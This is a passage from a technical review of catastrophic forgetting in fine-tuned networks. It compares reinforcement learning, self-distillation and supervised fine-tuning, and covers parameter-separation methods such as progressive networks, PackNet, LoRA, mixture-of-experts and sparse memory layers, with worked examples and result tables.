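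They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence from the original model π₀ to the fine-tuned model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

D = average over x of Σ_y π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Suppose a question has two good answers, and the original model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 10% and wrong answers 30%. Training that cuts wrong answers to 1% and keeps the 6:1 ratio between the good ones ends with a D of 0.78. Training on demonstrations that all use the second answer might end with the first at 1%, the second at 98% and wrong answers at 1%, which gives a D of 3.25. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved much further from the original. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first outcome because the answers it samples and reinforces are mostly ones the model already favours.

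To test this with little compute, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different labellings were correct. A curve based on D explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the weights explained 34 to 58%, and changes in hidden activations explained 52 to 55%. In the language models, D explained 71%.

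Two further experiments suggest that the choice of answers affects forgetting more than the algorithm does. Supervised training on the correct labelling with the smallest divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off.

They also checked whether reinforcement learning's advantage came from penalising wrong answers. On the chemistry task, an on-policy method that only reinforced correct answers retained about as much prior ability as one that also penalised wrong answers. An off-policy method that penalised wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

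This fits the first-order rule, since answers to which the model already assigns high probability leave smaller prediction gaps to correct. But D doesn't measure how much the new task overlaps with an old one, or show which old behaviour is at risk. Bell and Lawrence's networks forgot a great deal or almost nothing depending on the second task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal say they don't know why a larger divergence damages old knowledge.

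### Replications and contrary evidence

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap in Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. Their supervised data came from a larger Llama model. The table compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. Each cell gives two figures in percentage points: the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests.

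| Model | New task | Supervised: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
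| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues also trained models on correct answers sampled once from the original model, and these models still forgot a lot. Generating fresh answers at the start of every pass through the data mostly prevented this forgetting, and it takes less compute than sampling at every step.

They illustrate the difference with bell curves. When one curve had to cover both the old and the new task, supervised training lost slightly less of the overlap with the old task than reinforcement learning did (0.64 against 0.70). When the model had a separate curve for each task, reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one largely unchanged, while supervised training shifted probability away from the old curve. On this account, reinforcement learning's advantage depends on the model already keeping the tasks somewhat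 separate.

The evidence for D as a predictor of forgetting is weaker than the evidence for the finding it was meant to explain. Chen and colleagues report that D was not always linked to forgetting in their experiments. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old ability than a supervised one, even though its outputs diverged further from the original model's.

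Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) cites earlier work in which policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, overwrote old strategies as they adapted to new conditions. The language models in these comparisons could already do the new tasks some of the time. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if the model never samples a correct answer, as would often happen with an invented person's birthplace. Its good record may therefore come partly from being tested on tasks that suit it.

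### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but engineers often have only examples of good ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses such examples for on-policy training. The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, also receives an example answer and supplies its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

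On a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of problems alone and 100% when given a demonstration for each, which is unsurprising because the demonstration shows the correct tool call. The model given demonstrations, which serves as the teacher in SDFT, also stayed closer to the original model than one fine-tuned directly on them, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills under SDFT but lost them under supervised fine-tuning.

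*TMS* (2026) also reports that training on the model's own changing outputs, without any reward, can approximate reinforcement learning's advantage. *iSDFT* (2026) considers the original SDFT extreme because it moves the student all the way to the teacher, and proposes a way to limit that movement. According to a theoretical analysis in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning differ little in how well they learn a single task.

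### Better settings for supervised fine-tuning

Some of the gap may come from badly chosen settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran several of these comparisons and found that supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches forgot far less. On tool use, these settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, or about one question on a 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on old ones. Chen and colleagues had reported that a small learning rate couldn't reach the same performance on the new task. For Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama on general knowledge, Joshi and colleagues found settings that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

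They then compared supervised fine-tuning with SDFT on Qwen2.5-7B. For each method, they chose the settings with the largest gain on the new task minus the average drop on nine old abilities.

| New task | Supervised: gain / loss | SDFT: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

SDFT was clearly better than supervised fine-tuning only on the bar exam, though it also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Choosing settings only by performance on the new task harmed both methods. In chemistry, this raised supervised fine-tuning's score on the new task by another 2.2 points but lowered its score on old abilities by 7.1 points.

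These results weaken the claim that supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting because its data come from outside the model. They are weaker evidence against *RL's Razor*, which had already compared the best trade-offs across dozens of settings and whose experiments Joshi and colleagues didn't rerun. On-policy training probably helps, but by less than comparisons using one fixed recipe suggest.

Choosing better settings still requires testing the old behaviour. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the distance the parameters moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically. However, they didn't need to test all nine old abilities. On every task, three benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful prompts led to the same choice of settings as the full set. This works because most of the nine abilities tended to rise and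 fall together. An ability that doesn't change with the others could still be lost without affecting the choice.

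## Giving different behaviours separate parameters

In the two-parameter example, f_A = a + b has to rise from 0.3 to 1.3 while f_B = a and f_C = 1 − b stay the same. No setting of a and b does this, so no penalty, projection or replay scheme can achieve it. Adding a third parameter that only A uses removes the conflict. If f_A becomes a + b + c and training changes only c, then c ends at 1, f_A reaches 1.3, and the other two outputs don't change.

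### What the guarantee requires

A network computes its output on an input x using certain weights, perhaps some stored statistics, and perhaps parameters that choose which of its parts to run. If training changes none of these, the output on x can't change, because the network does the same arithmetic on the same numbers. Unlike the first-order rule, this holds for steps of any size and for any optimiser. It also protects behaviours nobody has thought to test, which penalties and replayed examples can't guarantee.

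A behaviour can change even when its own module is frozen, if training changes another part of the network that it depends on. Suppose a frozen module outputs 2h + 1, where h comes from a shared layer below it. If training moves h from 3 to 3.5 on an old input, the module's output rises from 7 to 8. In the study of soft prompts that combined skills, a skill could likewise fail when only the skill it was combined with changed. Blocking gradients to part of a network may also not be enough to freeze it, because weight decay, leftover momentum and batch normalisation can still change it.

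In a standard network, almost every input uses almost every parameter, so the guarantee protects almost no behaviour. It is useful only in a network designed so that different inputs use different parameters.

### Progressive networks

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, meet the condition in the simplest way. The engineer trains an ordinary network, called a column, on the first task, then freezes it and adds a second column for the second task. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below in its own column and, through extra connections, from the layer below in the old one. The new column can use the old column's features, but nothing flows the other way. An input for the first task runs through the first column alone and gives the same output as before.

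Each new column makes the network larger. If every layer has n units and each column connects fully to all earlier ones, column k needs about k × n² weights per layer, so ten columns need 55 times as many weights as one. Rusu and colleagues compress the signals from earlier columns, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Freezing also rules out backward transfer, so later training can't correct a mistake in an old column.

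### PackNet and task masks

PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik proposed in 2018, fits several tasks into a network of fixed size:

1. Train all the weights on the first task.
2. Set the smallest ones, say half, to zero, and retrain the rest briefly to repair the damage.
3. Freeze the weights that remain, and train the freed ones on the second task.
4. Prune and freeze again before each further task.

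The engineer also stores a mask, a record of which weights each task may use. When the network is used for the first task again, the mask switches off every weight trained later. Without the mask, inputs from the first task would also pass through the newer weights, which would change the outputs even though the old weights are frozen.

PackNet's guarantee starts only after the pruning. If an engineer prunes a pretrained network and retrains it on pictures of birds to recover lost accuracy, it may already have become worse at recognising cars before any weights are frozen. The network also runs out of free weights as tasks are added. If each task keeps half of the free weights, the fourth gets only 6% of the network for itself, though it can still use the frozen weights of the first three.

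Other methods leave all the weights fixed and learn only a mask for each task. At one bit per weight, a mask for a billion-parameter network takes 125 megabytes, so storage is rarely a problem. Identifying which task an input belongs to is harder, and progressive networks and PackNet have the same problem. In the class-incremental setting, this can be most of the difficulty. If each task's mask gives the right answer 90% of the time, a separate classifier picks the right mask for 95% of inputs, and the wrong mask always gives a wrong answer, accuracy is about 86%. Any later change to the classifier can lower that accuracy, even if the masks and the network's weights stay the same.

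### Modules that tasks share

Progressive networks and PackNet protect a whole task at a time. In compositional lifelong learning, tasks share modules. In a method Mendez and Eaton proposed in 2021, the learner first keeps its existing modules fixed and looks for a combination of them that solves the new task. It then adjusts the modules or adds one.

How much this protects old tasks depends on how often tasks share modules. Suppose each task uses three modules, picked at random. With ten modules in total, a new task has a 71% chance of sharing at least one with a given old task, and updating a shared module can change the old task's outputs. With 100 modules the chance falls to 9%, but the new task then gains little from what the network learned on earlier ones. Because sharing modules causes both the benefit and the interference, it seems unlikely that any module size avoids the trade-off.

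Getting a network to form real modules is also difficult. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, note that modular architectures can usually fit all their training tasks without dividing the work between modules, and often do. The loss rewards correct answers, and a network can answer the training data just as well whether or not its modules divide the work.

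They worked out when a network must find the true modules, using a teacher network that builds each task from a few modules out of a fixed set. The student sees only the tasks' inputs and outputs. Three conditions matter:

- Every module has to appear in some training task.
- The tasks have to link the modules together. A student that has perfectly learned the pairs 1+2, 2+3, 4+5 and 5+6 will probably fail on 1+6, because nothing made its versions of the first three modules fit its versions of the last three. Adding the pair 3+4 solves this.
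- The student can't have much more capacity than the teacher. With more modules than tasks, it could use one module per task and learn nothing about what they share.

When these conditions hold and data are unlimited, a student that fits a modest number of combinations can produce all the others. But a lifelong learner needs spare modules for tasks it hasn't been trained on yet, which conflicts with the third condition.

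Even the ideal result doesn't give separate parameters, because the student recovers the true modules only up to a linear mixture. Suppose the student's first module is the sum of two true modules and its second is their difference. The student can still build every task, but a task that needs only one true module uses both of the student's. Updating either of the student's modules would therefore change tasks that share no true modules. A network can combine skills in new ways without keeping them separate enough to protect them from later training.

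### What LoRA protects

LoRA's low-rank addition to a frozen weight matrix W₀ is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an activation vector x, the layer computes

W₀x + (α/r) B A x

where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. The original parameters don't change, which makes LoRA look like a case of separation. But the added term acts on every input for which BAx isn't zero. With rank 16 and 4,096 inputs, A responds to only 16 directions, and a random activation would have just 0.4% of its squared length in them. Real activations aren't random, and training turns A towards whatever the new data use. The low rank narrows the coupling between new and old inputs without cutting it.

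Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, measured the effect on Llama-2-7B. They trained it on code and on mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or sets of questions and answers. They measured general ability by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. The table gives each method's best score on the new task and its general ability late in training.

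| New data | New task: full / LoRA | General ability: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 / 22.4 | 54.5 / 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 / 49.8 | 41.4 / 50.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 / 20.3 | 61.3 / 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 / 63.4 | 55.9 / 56.7 |

All the LoRA figures are for rank 256 except the 50.9, which comes from a rank-64 adapter that learned less code. LoRA kept clearly more general ability than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly any more after training on mathematics. It also learned much less from raw text. Biderman and colleagues found it hard to say whether LoRA offers a better trade-off in general, because LoRA seemed better for code and full fine-tuning seemed slightly better for mathematics.

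### Later comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that LoRA's apparent advantage arose because Biderman and colleagues (2024) tested each method only at the learning rate that was best for learning the new task. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning learns less but also forgets less. When Liu and colleagues compared ranges of rates, they found, for every LoRA model, a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as the original training. When they went back to one rate per method, they reproduced the earlier finding.

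This is a good argument, but there is little evidence for it in larger models. Liu and colleagues tested mathematics, instructions and code on GPT-2-small, but only mathematics on Llama-2-7B. Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly ahead of LoRA on mathematics, so the case that favoured LoRA most, code on a model the size of Llama-2-7B, is still open.

Studies that compare the methods at one setting disagree. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA and with full fine-tuning until each had learned about the same number of new facts. Of the medical questions the model used to get right, it got 50.4% wrong after LoRA and 46.5% wrong after full fine-tuning. Losses in the other three subjects were about equal. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found similar losses, and suggests that LoRA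 helps only when the new data are far from what the model can already do. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still lost a good deal of the model's earlier ability. Adding a penalty on the adapter weights, based on how much they mattered to stand-ins for the old data, reduced that loss by roughly four percentage points.

Poor controls may explain some of this. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that introduced LoRA or a similar method. Only seven clearly reported tuning the learning rate separately for each method, with at least three values tried, and only nine reported how much results varied across repeated training runs. When Li, Lu and Liu tuned and compared six such methods themselves, plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, but they didn't include full fine-tuning.

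Han and colleagues' runs with a frozen output layer suggest that LoRA's low rank helps at high learning rates. It's less clear that low rank helps at learning rates tuned for both learning and retention.

### Merged and separate adapters

Engineers often merge a finished adapter by adding (α/r)BA to W₀, because this makes the model simpler to run. In the example that opened this section, merging would be like adding c to a itself. A's output would still be right, but B's would move from 0.2 to 1.2.

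Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in turn. When using LoRA, they merged the adapter into the model after each task and started a new one. Performance on earlier tasks fell much faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. They retrained each task's output layer before testing that task, so the result concerns the model's internal representations more than its answers.

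Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute the forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. They split each weight matrix into pieces, as Palit and colleagues did with the weight changes in OLMo. LoRA tended to add strong pieces whose directions resembled none in the original matrix, whereas full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing pieces. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%, while shrinking original pieces of similar strength made forgetting worse. The reduction in forgetting resembles the recovery of old facts in OLMo, although there the engineers had fine-tuned the whole model.

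Training in sequence doesn't always make LoRA forget more. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a BERT model forgot 19.9 points on average with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

If the engineer keeps the adapters separate and loads each one only for its own task, every input that runs without an adapter is guaranteed to get exactly the original model. A company that trains one adapter for each customer can do this easily because it knows who is asking, but a general chatbot would have to guess from the prompt which adapter to load. While a medical adapter is loaded, requests for a limerick or for help with a burglary also pass through it, so the guarantee doesn't cover behaviour in that session that the adapter's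 training never used.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Some language models use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace one MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router. The router gives each expert i a score r_i · h, where h is the token's representation and r_i is a learned vector for that expert. It sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights that depend on the scores. Training on a token updates only the experts that processed it, so if new and old data used different experts, training on the new data would leave the experts for the old data unchanged.

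Experts seldom divide up that neatly. Developers usually train the router to spread work evenly, which discourages it from reserving an expert for one subject. Changes to the router alone can also undo the protection. Suppose each token goes to its highest-scoring expert, and an old token scores 2.0 for expert 1 and 1.9 for expert 2. Training on a new token moves r_2 towards that token's representation, which raises the new token's score for expert 2 by 0.2. If the old token's representation overlaps with the new one's at 0.6 of full strength, the old token's score for expert 2 rises by 0.12, to 2.02. The old token now goes to expert 2, so its output may change completely even if both experts are frozen. The size of that change depends little on the size of the training step.

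Freezing the router helps only if its inputs are also fixed. The attention layers before it process every token, so training them changes h and therefore the router's scores. Adding a new expert for the new data can also change how old tokens are routed. Even if the old experts' scores stay the same, old tokens can go to the new expert whenever its score is higher.

Attention also makes the guarantee apply to whole prompts rather than single tokens. If one token in an old prompt passes through a changed expert, attention in the next layer can carry the result to the tokens after it.

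### Sparse memory fine-tuning

A memory layer takes the idea of experts much further, using a large table of slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer retrieves only the few slots whose keys best match it. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) built a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a million-slot memory layer in place of one MLP. The layer had four retrieval heads, each of which retrieved 32 slots per token.

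Fine-tuning every slot that the new data read still caused a lot of forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore update only slots that the new data use unusually often. For each batch, they score slot i by

[c(i) / Σ_j c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (n_i + 1)]

where c(i) counts how often the batch read the slot, N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and n_i is how many of those read it. Suppose a batch reads one slot 1,000 times and another 100 times. If 900 of the ordinary batches read the first and only four read the second, the second scores about five times as high. They then train the values of the top-scoring slots, 500 for a single fact, and freeze everything else, including the keys.

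To test this, they taught models 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and measured the score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions.

| Method | Fall in the Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. A second test, on Wikipedia paragraphs, also showed much less forgetting for the same amount learned.

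The comparison isn't quite even, because the sparse method used plain gradient descent and the other two used AdamW. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW. LoRA forgot less with plain gradient descent than with AdamW. Its Natural Questions score fell to 0.09, compared with 0.14 in runs whose steps were too small for the model to learn anything. But it scored only 0.58 on the new facts, while the sparse method scored above 0.7. So the sparse method's advantage looks real, though the gap between 71% and 11% probably overstates it.

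Of the designs for language models, this one comes closest to providing the guarantee without a task label. The keys and the layers below are frozen, so an old prompt always retrieves the same slots. If training has changed none of those slots, the output is identical, which an engineer can check by logging which slots the prompt reads. Few prompts are likely to avoid every changed slot. If training has changed 1% of the slots and tokens read slots at random, a token has a 28% chance of avoiding all the changed ones, and a prompt of 100 tokens has practically no chance. Choosing slots that ordinary text rarely reads improves the odds greatly, but most of the protection probably comes from keeping the changes small and rare rather than from prompts avoiding them completely.

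The comparison text also determines what the method protects. When Lin and colleagues used the new trivia questions themselves for comparison, the model forgot significantly more. Even with ordinary text, a slot that holds an obscure old fact may appear in none of the 1,000 batches and so look unused. Null-space editing puts rare knowledge at risk for the same reason.

Most published models have no memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs in three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B with new memory layers, which they trained on general conversations until the model had recovered. They report less forgetting afterwards than with full fine-tuning. But replacing the MLPs is itself a large change to the model, and the recovery training restores only the behaviours that its data exercise. The paper is also inconsistent about the amount of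 recovery data and the task used for fine-tuning, so its results deserve little weight.

### Inserting a block that changes nothing at first

An engineer who runs out of capacity can also add layers to a trained network. Khemais (2026), in *Exact Network Surgery*, describes a way to do this without changing any output at the moment of insertion. The new block turns its input x into

x + αR(x)

where R is a randomly initialised set of layers and α is a single trainable number, the gate. With α = 0, the block passes x through unchanged. Khemais inserted one into a small language model and compared 1,600 logits before and after. All of them were identical to the last bit. This depends on R(x) being finite, because a computer doesn't evaluate zero times infinity as zero.

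LoRA starts in a similar way, with B set to zero so that BA adds nothing. In both cases, only one of the two factors can start at zero. If α and R's final weights both start at zero, each one's gradient is multiplied by the other, so both gradients are zero. The block then leaves the function unchanged but never learns. In Khemais's test of this version, the block's gradients stayed at exactly zero for 600 steps.

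With a random R, the first training step moves the gate to

α = −η g · R(x)

where η is the learning rate and g is the rate at which the loss changes with the block's output on the training example. The gate has no way to apply this change to the new example alone. If α becomes 0.01 and R outputs 2 for some old input, the block's output for that input shifts by 0.02, and every layer above receives the altered value. Insertion guarantees that the network starts from its old function. Once training resumes, the new block is a shared parameter like any other.

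A small gate also doesn't mean that the function has stayed close to the original. The block's output differs from its input by |α| times the size of R(x), and R can grow. In another experiment, Khemais froze the original network and trained only the block, at several learning rates for R. At the highest rate, the gate ended at 0.108, but R had grown 45-fold and the measured shift was 1.125. At the lowest rate, which also used weight decay, the gate ended at 0.626 and the shift was 0.152. Khemais ran each setting once, and the shift measures how far the block's output moved, not how much the model forgot.

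If the original network stays frozen, the engineer can recover the old function exactly by setting the gate back to zero, but this also removes whatever the block has learned. To keep both, the engineer needs a rule for which inputs should skip the block.
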